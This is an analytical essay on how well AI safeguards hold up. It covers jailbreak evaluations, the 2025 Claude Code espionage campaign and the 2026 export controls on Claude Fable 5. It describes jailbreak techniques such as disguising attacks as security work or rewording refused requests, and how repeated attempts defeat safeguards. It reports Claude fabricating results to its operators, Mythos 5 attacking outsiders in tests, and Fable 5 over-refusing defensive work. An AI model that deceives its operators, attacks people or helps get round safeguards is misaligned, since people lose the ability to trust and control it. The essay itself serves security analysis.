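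Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, found that Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied, without a jailbreak, with almost every request to write harmful persuasion on topics such as radicalisation. Recent GPT and Claude models complied with almost no requests on the extreme topics. Gemini 3 Pro complied without being tricked, so how Google trained and protected it explains its compliance better than a lack of intelligence does.

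### How reliable are the tests?

The position paper *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) argues that bias and noise enter tests of this kind at every stage. Researchers use small sets of requests and compare attacks that get one attempt with attacks that get many. Results can also depend on technical details that researchers often don't report, such as the template that formats a conversation or the numerical precision used to run the model.

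Panfilov and colleagues used 50 requests from HarmBench. In a test of that size, small differences between models may be due to chance. An attack that would succeed on half of all such requests could easily score anywhere between 36% and 64% on a random sample of 50.

The teams also define success differently. The UK AI Security Institute looks for answers nearly as accurate as those of an unprotected model. FAR.AI requires success on 75% of the requests in a domain, but does not check accuracy. Anthropic's strictest measure requires answers to all eight questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. A system could therefore have a universal jailbreak under one team's definition but not under another's.

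Safeguards look weaker against attacks spread over several turns of a conversation than they do on FAR.AI's leaderboard. Cisco (2026), which sells AI security products, found that such attacks sometimes succeeded against every leading model it tested, including the latest from OpenAI and Anthropic. The lowest success rate was 7.89%, for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. Cisco's test included hate speech, profanity and specialised advice, which companies have less reason to block than help with weapons.

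These problems weaken some results more than others. Noise could plausibly explain a difference of a few percentage points, but not why FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two models and none in two others under nearly identical conditions.

### Why a 1% failure rate is high

Suppose each attempt to get past a safeguard has a 1% chance of succeeding, independent of the other attempts. The safeguard then has a 99% chance of holding on each attempt, but only about a 0.7% chance (0.99^500) of holding on all 500. An attacker who makes 500 attempts therefore has about a 99.3% chance of succeeding at least once.

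| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 500 attempts | 5,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | 99.3% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 39% | 99.3% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 39% |

If a safeguard is made ten times as reliable, an attacker needs about ten times as many attempts to get past it. That is a serious obstacle for a person typing prompts by hand, but a much smaller one for a program.

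Real attempts are not independent, because a classifier that recognises a technique may also block 500 slight variations of it. If half of all requests succeed on 2% of attempts and the other half never succeed, the average success rate is still 1%, but an attacker who makes 500 attempts at a randomly chosen request has only about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once. Panfilov and colleagues cite research showing that success rises with the number of attempts according to a power law, more slowly than it would if attempts were independent. They also cite work showing how this pattern can arise when some requests are much harder to jailbreak than others.

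Attackers also learn from their failures. Once an attacker finds a universal jailbreak, the chance that the next request succeeds may rise from 1% to more than 75%. A company can lower it again by closing the account or fixing the flaw.

The calculation helps explain why Willison called 99% a failing grade in application security. Willison (2025) defended that standard by comparing prompt injection with SQL injection, the database attack he named it after. Programmers can prevent SQL injection completely with parameterised queries, which keep commands separate from data. If a programmer makes a mistake, correcting it restores full protection. Willison argues that if these measures were only 99% effective, nothing people do with SQL databases would be safe. Attackers look for the 1% of inputs that work and use them repeatedly, rather than choosing inputs at random.

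His standard makes most sense where one successful attack does great damage, as when an agent has access to a user's email. It is harder to apply to jailbreaks, because nobody has an equivalent of parameterised queries for a chatbot. An imperfect safeguard may still be useful if it makes an attacker give up or gives the company time to notice the attack. An average success rate is weak evidence of whether a safeguard will do either, so the hours and costs that Davies's team and FAR.AI measured are more informative.

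### Skill at mathematics and reliable refusal

Jailbreaks still work on models from the developers of the most competent systems, which suggests that general incompetence is not the cause. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported on his blog. This algebraic counterpart of the claim that P ≠ NP had been open since the late 1970s. Both proofs came with versions that a computer can check. Davies's team had broken every system it tested from these companies, and Cisco's attacks still sometimes worked on their 2026 models.

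The proofs may have come from stronger models than the ones the red-teamers attacked. But the models people jailbroke in 2025 and 2026 were much better at mathematics and science than those of 2022, so general incompetence is not a plausible explanation for their failures.

Repeated attempts may help explain how a model can be highly skilled yet unreliable at refusing requests. A model that finds a valid proof on 1% of its attempts will probably find one within 500. A proof checker can discard the failures, so a mathematician needs only one success. A safeguard that fails on 1% of attempts will probably also fail within 500, and it has to work every time against someone who is trying to defeat it.

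Marcus could reply that a model can prove theorems without understanding what its developer has forbidden. This claim is narrower than one of general incompetence, but FAR.AI's results are evidence against it too. Timm and colleagues asked the models whether the chemistry and explosives requests were harmful. Every model, including those that were easy to jailbreak, recognised nearly all of the plainly worded requests as harmful and refused them. The models might still have failed to recognise the same requests in disguise. Experiments on the causes of jailbreaks test that possibility more directly.

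A skeptic might also say that Claude and GPT did well only because classifiers protected them. The UK AI Security Institute's findings partly support this, since the institute credits added layers of defence for much of the progress. But Anthropic's larger classifier is a fine-tuned language model. If it can recognise disguised requests for weapons while refusing only one ordinary request in 2,000, recognising them is not beyond language models.

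### What the companies' effort has achieved

The tests also provide some evidence against the more pessimistic interpretation, that jailbreaks show developers cannot control increasingly capable systems. If every advance in capability made control harder, attacks should have become easier, but attacks on the best-defended models became much harder in the areas where companies concentrated their effort. Even Grok improved in biology, where the red-teamer's combinations included 10 universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, although Grok 4.5 did no better in the other four domains.

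FAR.AI concludes in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that "Security today is a choice, not a limit of technology." This fairly describes the gap between the four companies, because every weakness the team found belonged to a known class of attack with a known defence. But it is too optimistic about security in general. FAR.AI did not use the adaptive attacks that work best against strong safeguards, and Davies thought in December 2025 that developers were "a long way from cracking it" against dedicated attackers.

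The evidence now supports a more limited warning about misuse. Developers can make a jailbreak expensive, but nobody has shown that they can stop a skilled and persistent attacker. Safeguards also differ so much between companies that an attacker can try another model. In July 2026, by FAR.AI's estimates, an attacker willing to use either model could have paid less to jailbreak Grok than Claude.

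The progress is less relevant to misalignment. Classifiers limit what a user can get out of a model, but they don't show that training has given the model the right aims. Nobody had jailbroken Claude Mythos 5 when it attacked outsiders in the July 2026 test, though the testers had switched off its cyber classifiers. Similar monitoring might limit the damage from a model with the wrong aims, but it wouldn't correct them. Anthropic wrote in its original paper, in a passage that Willison quotes, that it could update the classifiers' written rules to cover misalignment.

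The UK AI Security Institute expects the cost of building a model with any given ability to keep falling, so other developers will eventually offer the same ability with weaker protection. It claims only that strong safeguards on the leading models can delay this and give defenders time to prepare, which it calls an "adaptation buffer". Its report put open-weight models four to eight months behind the best closed ones. The buffer will be shorter if another company releases an equally capable closed model that is easy to jailbreak.

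## The Claude Code espionage campaign of 2025

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that spies had jailbroken Claude Code, a version of Claude for programmers that can run commands and operate other software. The group wanted to break into other people's networks, unlike red-teamers. Within days, a US senator cited the case as a reason to regulate AI, and Yann LeCun told him that he had been fooled.

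### What Anthropic reported

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September and confirmed "a handful of successful intrusions". Over the next ten days it traced the operation, banned accounts as it found them and notified affected organisations.

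The attackers misrepresented their purpose to Claude so that each task looked like legitimate security work. A person chose the target. Software the group had built then directed Claude through most of the operation, from surveying the target's systems to sorting the stolen data by intelligence value.

Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the "tactical" work. People stepped in at perhaps four to six important decision points per campaign, such as whether to approve a break-in or which data to take. In one example, finding and exploiting a weakness took Claude one to four hours and a human operator two to ten minutes. In another, extracting a database took Claude two to six hours and the operator five to twenty minutes. The operator's share of the total time was between 1% and 14% in both cases.

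Anthropic also admitted in the report that Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data". Claude claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work and presented public information as an important discovery. The attackers had to check its results, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous cyberattacks.

Anthropic was less careful in a shorter version on its website, where it mentioned only occasional errors. It also wrote at first that the AI had made thousands of requests per second, then corrected this the next day to thousands of requests, "often multiple per second".

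### Murphy, LeCun and the security professionals

Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, responded to the claim of autonomy in a post that Common Dreams quoted, writing "This is going to destroy us" unless the country immediately made AI regulation a priority. Scott Wiener, a California state senator who had worked on legislation about catastrophic AI risks, complained that the industry, except for Anthropic, was still seeking a federal ban on state AI rules.

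Some groups that worry about AI were more measured. CivAI, a nonprofit that demonstrates AI's dangers to the public, described the campaign as the most practical real-world example of this kind of misuse. But its *Takeaways from the Anthropic cyberattack report* added that nobody could tell exactly how much labour the 80% to 90% figure represented. The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, announced "the dawn of a new era" in an article but also noted that human hackers had monitored the AI's work.

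LeCun, then still Meta's chief AI scientist, told Murphy that he was "being played by people who want regulatory capture", meaning companies that want rules written in their own favour. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Unveils AI-Driven Online Espionage Plot, But Meta's AI Expert Disagrees*, he accused them of using "dubious studies" to get open-source models "regulated out of existence". The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture* noted that David Sacks had made a similar accusation against Anthropic.

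Many security professionals had a more practical complaint. Threat reports normally list traces of the attack, such as web domains or file signatures, so that other organisations can look for them on their own networks. Anthropic published none of these "indicators of compromise" and did not name the hacking tools involved. One consultant quoted by The Stack rated the report "90% Flex 10% Value". Another security professional, Daniel Card, called it "a marketing stunt" in a post quoted by heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*.

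People drew different conclusions from the group's use of existing tools. Anthropic wrote that the group had relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools for testing security and had developed little of its own, which alarmed the company because other groups could copy the method. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, wrote on LinkedIn that the techniques were "all off-the-shelf things which have existing detections". Both views can be right, since attackers can quickly adopt a method that defenders already know how to detect.

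### Did it happen as described?

The public must rely mostly on Anthropic's account of what happened. The company holds the records of what the attackers asked Claude to do, and its report names no victims. Jacob Klein, who leads its threat intelligence team, said in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that Anthropic had privately given indicators of compromise to technology firms, research laboratories and others with which it has information-sharing agreements. Some outside specialists could therefore check part of the account, but this does not help defenders who did not receive the indicators.

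Klein also explained why the company blamed China. The group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state hackers, and its targets matched the likely goals of China's Ministry of State Security. The operators mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. A careful impostor could imitate a work schedule, so the overlaps with earlier hackers are stronger evidence. Klein said there was other evidence that he could not reveal. China's foreign ministry said Anthropic had made accusations without evidence, according to the Washington Examiner's *State-sponsored Chinese hackers used American AI technology to carry out cybercrimes*.

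Someone gave Claude the report and asked whether it contained any evidence that the group was Chinese. Claude answered that it contained none, and LeCun reposted the result. This was a fair criticism of the published text, but Claude could not see any evidence that Anthropic had withheld.

Others wondered why Chinese spies would choose an American model. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that she would have expected them to build something in-house, since a company like Anthropic was likely to notice them. She suggested that the spies wanted to be noticed, as a message to Washington. A more mundane possibility is that Claude Code was the best tool available and the group accepted the risk.

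Independent evidence makes the general story more believable. In October 2025, the security firm Volexity reported on another group with suspected links to China. According to The Stack, Volexity had "a high degree of confidence" that the group used language models, partly because the group made so many nonsensical decisions. Volexity did publish indicators of compromise, which shows that a company can do so in a case like this.

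Anthropic had exaggerated before. In 2024 its security chief, Jason Clinton, wrote that the company's Opus model could find complex software vulnerabilities with "trivial prompting". The security researcher Sean Heelan pointed out that the model appeared to have invented both the bug in Clinton's example and the patch for it.

Anthropic probably did not invent the campaign, because it says it notified the victims and the authorities, any of whom could have contradicted it. Its percentages are less trustworthy because they are the company's own estimates, which nobody outside it can recalculate.

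### How much the AI added

Dan Tentler, the founder of the security firm Phobos Group, did not believe that attackers could get so much out of models that frustrated everyone else. In remarks that Common Dreams quoted from Ars Technica, he asked why the models gave these attackers what they wanted "90% of the time". But Anthropic's figure was an estimate of the AI's share of the work, which could be 90% even in an attack that failed. Most of the attacks apparently did fail, since The Verge Today reported that the hackers stole sensitive data from four victims, about 13% of the roughly 30 targets.

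Others had already shown that this kind of automation was possible. Earlier in 2025, researchers at New York University had used a publicly available version of ChatGPT to automate large parts of a ransomware attack. An AI tool from the startup XBOW had topped the leaderboard at HackerOne, a company that pays people to report software vulnerabilities.

The 80% to 90% figure leaves out some of the human work. Klein told CyberScoop that people had built the software that directed Claude, and that this was the hardest part of the operation. He also said that the campaign would have taken a team of about ten without Claude, but that it still needed a human operator.

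His estimate is consistent with the report's upper figure. If AI does 90% of the work, people do a tenth of what they did before, so one person can do the work of ten. If AI does 80%, one person can do the work of five. Small additions to the human share therefore make a large difference. If AI does 90% of the original work, but checking its invented findings takes as much time as the remaining 10%, one person can do the work of five instead of ten.

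Anthropic inferred the division of labour from the speed, number and pattern of requests to Claude, so it may have missed people checking results on their own computers. A high rate of requests shows that nobody was typing each one by hand, but a conventional program can also send requests quickly.

Nobody knows how many of the 30 organisations the same hackers would have broken into with ordinary automated tools, which is the most important comparison to make. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the campaign but wrote, "We still don't know which tasks were truly accelerated by AI."

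The evidence supports the claim that AI saved a skilled group a lot of work. It gives weaker support to Anthropic's further claim that less experienced groups could "now potentially" carry out attacks on this scale, because Anthropic itself described GTG-1002 as well resourced and professionally coordinated.

### Whether the jailbreak mattered

The attackers had to deceive Claude because Anthropic had trained it to refuse this kind of work. But it is hard to tell how much the refusals protected anyone. Security testers look for weaknesses and try passwords every day with the network owner's permission, and many of their requests would look the same as the spies'. Narayanan and Kapoor's example of a phishing email poses the same problem. They had also expected an account's history to reveal more than a single request would, and Anthropic detected this attack because the activity went on for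 so long.

Missing context only partly excuses Claude. A careful human tester would want proof that the target had agreed to the test, whereas Claude seems to have accepted the operators' word. On Marcus's view of language models, this might show that Claude did not understand the rule against helping criminals, but Claude might equally have understood the rule and believed a lie. Anthropic published none of the conversations, so outsiders cannot tell which explanation is better.

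The case is evidence about misuse, but only weak evidence about misalignment. The spies had told Claude a false story, whereas Claude Mythos 5 continued its attack in the 2026 replays even when it had been told the truth. Claude misled its operators by inventing results, but this looks more like ordinary unreliability than disobedience. That unreliability, which skeptics complain about, probably helped the victims.

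The group might also have managed without a jailbreak by using an open-weight model with its refusals removed, which no company would have been monitoring. Lawfare's *Fighting AI Cyberattacks Starts with Knowing They're Happening* (2026) argues that Anthropic caught the campaign only because it ran on the company's own platform, and that undetected attacks are far more alarming. If so, jailbreaking Claude may have given the spies a better tool but also made them more likely to be caught.

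### What Anthropic stood to gain

LeCun's charge is about motive, so it could be true even if every detail in the report is accurate. Anthropic did have something to gain, since it sells AI and the report advises security teams to start using AI for defence. The report also presents Claude as able to do the work of "entire teams of experienced hackers", and its mistaken claim of thousands of requests per second made Claude look more formidable.

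There is less evidence for the specific accusation that Anthropic wanted to regulate open-source models out of existence. In its report, Anthropic calls for better safeguards, better detection and more information sharing between companies, but it does not call for legislation or discuss open-weight models. The attackers also used Anthropic's closed model, so the episode is a weak argument for trusting closed models over open ones.

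Others used the report to argue for controls. An article in Just Security recommended both stronger cyber defences and "managing the proliferation of AI capabilities", a policy that could include limits on open models. LeCun was therefore right that the story might encourage rules he opposed, whatever Anthropic intended. He also had an interest in the matter, since Meta had built much of its AI strategy around releasing model weights.

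Both sides' interests are a reason to want evidence from someone who does not sell AI models, but they cannot show whether the attack happened or how much the AI contributed.

### The attacks of 2026

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that advises British organisations on security, supplied some of that evidence a year later. Its post *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) describes attacks using "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that direct AI agents through a cyberattack. On 24 November, the journalist Alexander Martin reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026) that the agency had seen this rise across several sectors since September.

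The programs worked faster than human attackers working without them, searched more thoroughly, learned immediately from their failures and cost little to run. But the NCSC found that the weaknesses the attackers exploited were not new, and the agents' tools did only what a typical attacker could already do. The attacks were also noisy and therefore easy to detect, although the agency warned that future programs might be stealthier. Good security practice could have prevented nearly all of the attacks.

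This supports much of what Beaumont and the other critics had said about the 2025 report. The techniques were still familiar and existing defences still worked against them. It also fits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that the best place to stop misuse is usually downstream of the model.

Anthropic's forecast that many more attackers would use these techniques has also held up well. According to Klein, the hardest part of the 2025 operation was building the software that directed Claude. By November 2026, the NCSC could name six such programs, which it described as originally meant for red-teaming. The most prominent, Artex, was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission, and the FBI warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it. The lack of a ready-made program had been a good reason to doubt that less skilled groups could repeat the campaign, but that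 reason is now much weaker.

AI can help attackers do more damage without giving them any new technique. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of organisations have left a known weakness unrepaired. A group that can examine 30 organisations a month will find one or two it can break into. If AI lets the group examine 300, it will find about 15. Card had mocked the alarm over Anthropic's report by pointing out that most organisations cannot even get people to choose decent passwords. That is a good reason to fix the passwords first, but it also means that attacks requiring less work will succeed against many organisations.

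The increase came later than some of the language of 2025 implied. Anthropic had written in its summary that "a fundamental change has occurred in cybersecurity". But Martin (2026) wrote that September, in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, that nobody had observed a rise in attacks comparable to the record number of software patches. On 3 November he reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had still not seen a corresponding rise in the exploitation of vulnerabilities. The NCSC's finding, three weeks later, rests partly on incidents that organisations reported, and the noisiest attacks are the easiest to notice and attribute to AI, so the true number could be higher.

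The 2026 record tells us more about how cheap attacks have become than about jailbreaks. According to the NCSC, attackers combined the programs with cheap open models or with access bought from illegal resellers. Attackers may not need to jailbreak an open model. Resellers can give them access to closed models, where refusals and monitoring still matter, but a company will find it harder to know who is using an account. Better refusals in Claude would therefore have prevented only some of these attacks.

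In the spring of 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *Cyberattacks & Datacenter Moratorium Bill* said that language models "dramatically lower the bar" for successful attacks. The NCSC's evidence supports this if "the bar" means the labour and money an attack requires, but it does not show that AI gave attackers abilities they would otherwise have lacked.

That may not stay true for long. On 1 December, the NCSC issued a warning, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability* (2026), after two AI models solved the hardest simulated network that the UK AI Security Institute had built for hacking tests. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the institute had not planted any flaw in the network. The NCSC still recommended familiar precautions, but on a much shorter timetable. It advised organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet and install security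 patches within hours.

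## The US order against Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

On 12 June 2026, the US government imposed export controls on two Anthropic models after Amazon reported a way around one model's safeguards. Anthropic withdrew both models worldwide the same day. They were the first AI models to come under export controls, according to *Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5 export*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Nobody reported any harm from the jailbreak, and the one outside expert known to have read Amazon's report denied that it described a jailbreak.

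### The executive order of 2 June

Ten days before the controls, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on the security risks of advanced AI. According to Reddy's *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, it instructs national security agencies to build a classified benchmark of what AI models can do in cyberattacks. The agencies must also design a framework through which developers can voluntarily ask whether an unreleased model is capable enough to be covered. The government wanted access to such models 30 days before their general release. The period was 90 days in an earlier draft, according to *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, a LessWrong post.

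*Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, quotes a clause denying that the order authorises "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". But the paper adds that the benchmark would give a future licensing system a way to measure when a model has become dangerous, which is much of what such a system would need.

The order divided the testing among several security bodies, including the National Security Agency. It did not give the central role to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that evaluates AI models. Days later, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations, according to *AISN #75*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks.

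The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that the administration did not finalise the framework until early August. Anthropic therefore had no finished procedure to follow when it released its new models in June.

### From release to shutdown

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to trusted organisations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme.

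On Friday 12 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told White House officials that researchers had found a way to bypass Fable 5's guardrails, according to PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*. Amazon has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and runs its models for customers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then had a series of tense calls with officials including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. We Got This Covered, a news site relaying Politico's reporting, says Bessent told Amodei he was making a "bad decision" by not withdrawing the model voluntarily.

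The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 that afternoon. It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model, inside or outside the United States. Americans could legally have continued to use both models. But the order took effect immediately, and Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", so it could only be sure of complying by cutting off all users.

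The order's legal basis was doubtful. US rules can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export, but an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog calls these rules "a strained fit" for a chatbot. A user receives the model's answers, which do not exist until the user asks for them, and the Commerce Department's export bureau has said that potential access to something is not a release of it. The department also could not easily have added the model itself to its list of controlled items, because in 2025 it had rescinded the rule that would have created a category for model weights. Anthropic complied without challenging the order in court.

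Over the weekend Anthropic flew senior technical staff to Washington, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026). On 26 June the government let the company restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

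### What the Amazon researchers did

Anthropic privately gave the report to Katie Moussouris, who described it in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers had collected open-source code with publicly known vulnerabilities and written new code with deliberate flaws. They asked Fable 5, Mythos and the older Claude model Opus to review the code for security issues, and Fable 5 refused. They then asked the models to "fix this code" and took several manual steps to turn the results into scripts that tested whether the repairs worked.

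Moussouris thought this was ordinary defensive work: finding a flaw, fixing it and confirming that the fix works. She argued that nobody could remove the ability without making the model worse at repairing software, and joked about printing T-shirts with the words "fix this code" and a notice that the shirt was a munition.

An attacker could still compare a repaired file with the original to find the flaw, and anyone still running the original is vulnerable. Anthropic also confirmed that in one case Fable 5 produced code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability, which sounds more serious than Moussouris's account. The two descriptions may refer to the same code, because a script can test a repair by trying to trigger the original flaw.

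Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models, and several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested could produce the exploit demonstration, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 and Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but anyone with the report could check it. Moussouris, who has read the report and serves on a Commerce Department advisory committee, also considered the technique harmless.

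Neither Amazon nor the government published the report, so few others could check it. *Fable Export Control Is Bully Economics*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, called this secrecy a "red flag".

### Was it a jailbreak?

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the day of the order, relied on the difference between universal and narrow jailbreaks. The company said that testers, including the US government and the UK AI Security Institute, had attacked Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours before the release without finding a universal jailbreak. It expected somebody to find one eventually. It aimed to make universal jailbreaks very difficult to develop, keep other jailbreaks narrow, and catch successful attacks through monitoring. To support this monitoring, the company had begun keeping customers' data for 30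 days, which some customers disliked.

Anthropic added a further category, minor jailbreaks, after the controls ended. Its classifiers block clearly harmful requests, such as one to build a chain of exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as a request to find vulnerabilities. They also block some requests that are probably harmless but resemble the others. Anthropic calls this a "safety margin" and had made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A minor jailbreak can make the model answer requests in the margin, or sometimes ambiguous ones, but cannot make it give the help that the safeguards mainly exist to prevent. Anthropic put the Amazon technique in this category.

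By the usual definition of a jailbreak, Anthropic's account is more accurate than Moussouris's, because Fable 5 refused one request and then did much of the same work when the researchers reworded it. In an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos Export Ban*, Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, acknowledged that Amazon had got past a protection but said that other models did not have that protection. On this view, there was a jailbreak only because Anthropic, out of caution, had not allowed Fable 5 to review code for flaws, as OpenAI allowed GPT-5.5 to do.

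Moussouris was right about harm, which is the more important question. Counting jailbreaks without considering what they get the model to do would penalise developers for adding safeguards, because a model that refuses nothing cannot be jailbroken.

### The administration's account

David Sacks, a co-chair of the president's council of science advisers and formerly the administration's AI "czar", gave the administration's side the next day. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had broken the guardrails separating Fable from Mythos's unrestricted cyber abilities. He said officials had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and had "reluctantly" imposed the controls when Amodei declined. Sacks thought Anthropic was inconsistent to call a bypass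 unimportant after lobbying to have Mythos regulated as a cyberweapon. He said his account was what he believed after talking to people inside and outside government.

Unnamed officials were harsher. One told Fox Business that Anthropic had not taken the concerns seriously and had claimed that Amodei was unreachable at a wellness retreat (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). A source close to Anthropic denied that there had been a retreat and said its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. Another official told Politico that the controls came "after begging them for hours to work with us" (quoted in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*). Anthropic's side said the first call contained no details, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes.

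Both sides' accounts imply that officials asked for the model to be withdrawn and that Amodei had not agreed before the order arrived. The accounts differ on whether he also refused to fix the flaw. Not withdrawing a model within hours is different from refusing to repair it, and Anthropic repaired the model later that month.

The accounts of what Amazon achieved are harder to reconcile. In Axios's *Scoop* (2026), an official said another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos. Fox Business reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that opened the full cyber abilities of the stronger model. Moussouris did not describe any such result, and Stamos said Amazon did not claim it. An official said the NSA had verified Amazon's findings, but verifying that Fable 5 answered does not show that the answer was dangerous. The NSA might have had other evidence, but it has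 not published any.

A source told Semafor that the White House had acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said officials had not mentioned this in their conversations about the jailbreak.

### The demand for a fix

By 18 June, officials were telling reporters that Anthropic had to solve the problem before Fable 5 could return, and that the company should stop saying officials had exaggerated it. Zhang (张) described this as an ultimatum in *白宫向Anthropic摊牌*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The NSA had concluded that users could get around the safeguards on Mythos's sensitive abilities in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology. Officials also wanted Anthropic to search for jailbreaks in all its leading models and report them, because neither the NSA nor CAISI had enough staff to track every possible jailbreak of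 every model.

This demand could mean blocking the particular technique that Amazon had found or making the safeguards impossible to circumvent. Nobody seems to know how to do the second, since the UK AI Security Institute has broken every system it tested. Zhang warned that the whole industry would come under pressure if having no jailbreaks became an unwritten condition of release. Anthropic had already said that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

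Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI and its risks, thought even the first was impossible. He argued in *AI #173* that a model either has the skill to write secure code or does not, and that a classifier cannot separate defensive from offensive uses of that skill. In his view, Anthropic could either stop blocking similar requests, which would leave nothing to circumvent, or remove much of Fable 5's ability to program.

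As with Narayanan and Kapoor's phishing email, a defender and an attacker can send the same request. The outcome only partly confirmed what Mowshowitz and Moussouris expected. Anthropic was able to train a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. But as the two had warned, the fix made the model less useful, because the classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

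The government accepted this, so in practice it did not require unbreakable safeguards. A persistent user could probably get past a classifier that fails in just under 1% of cases. That matters little here, because the user could get the same help from a weaker model without a jailbreak.

### Critics of the order

On 15 June, dozens of cybersecurity specialists published an open letter, organised by Stamos, asking the administration to "Free Fable". According to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, they wrote that models of the Mythos class were "quite good" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities but "not uniquely good", and that AI had been doing this better than people since the previous year. They added that Fable 5 was so reluctant to help with security work that specialists were joking about it the day it was released.

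The letter defended Anthropic partly by playing down its model. In the interview, Stamos accepted that Mythos was probably the best model, especially at writing working exploits, but he blamed Anthropic for presenting it as far beyond its rivals. Two weeks after the letter, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 could find and exploit vulnerabilities "more effectively than any other model". Stamos distinguished finding a single flaw, which many models can do cheaply, from spending hours on a huge body of code and combining flaws into a complete attack. Amazon had not got Fable 5 to do the second, which is also expensive. Stamos said that Palo Alto Networks, a security company, had reportedly spent about a million dollars running Mythos on its own code.

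He compared the order with the US aviation regulator's grounding of a Boeing plane. In that case, Boeing knows which rule is involved and what it must do to get the plane flying again, whereas Anthropic had no written standard to meet. He gave two possible explanations for the officials' conduct. The charitable one was that they had panicked over something they did not fully understand, and the other was that they wanted to punish a company they disliked. Earlier that year, the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare.

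Sacks denied any connection with that dispute. The controls singled out Anthropic, although other companies' models could do what Amazon had shown. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argued that a real national security rule would have applied to all of them. But two weeks later the administration pressed OpenAI to limit the release of a new model, which is hard to explain as hostility to Anthropic. Officials' dislike of Anthropic may have affected how roughly they treated the company without being their reason for acting.

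People worried about catastrophic risks had mixed reactions. The Effective Altruism Forum post complained that the government had singled out the laboratory many regard as the most careful. Anthropic had lost customers' goodwill by restricting Fable 5 and invited scrutiny by publicising what Mythos could do. If companies conclude that warnings lead to shutdowns, they may give fewer warnings. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result "the worst version" of a licensing system, because officials had acted after the release, without formal tests or agreed thresholds.

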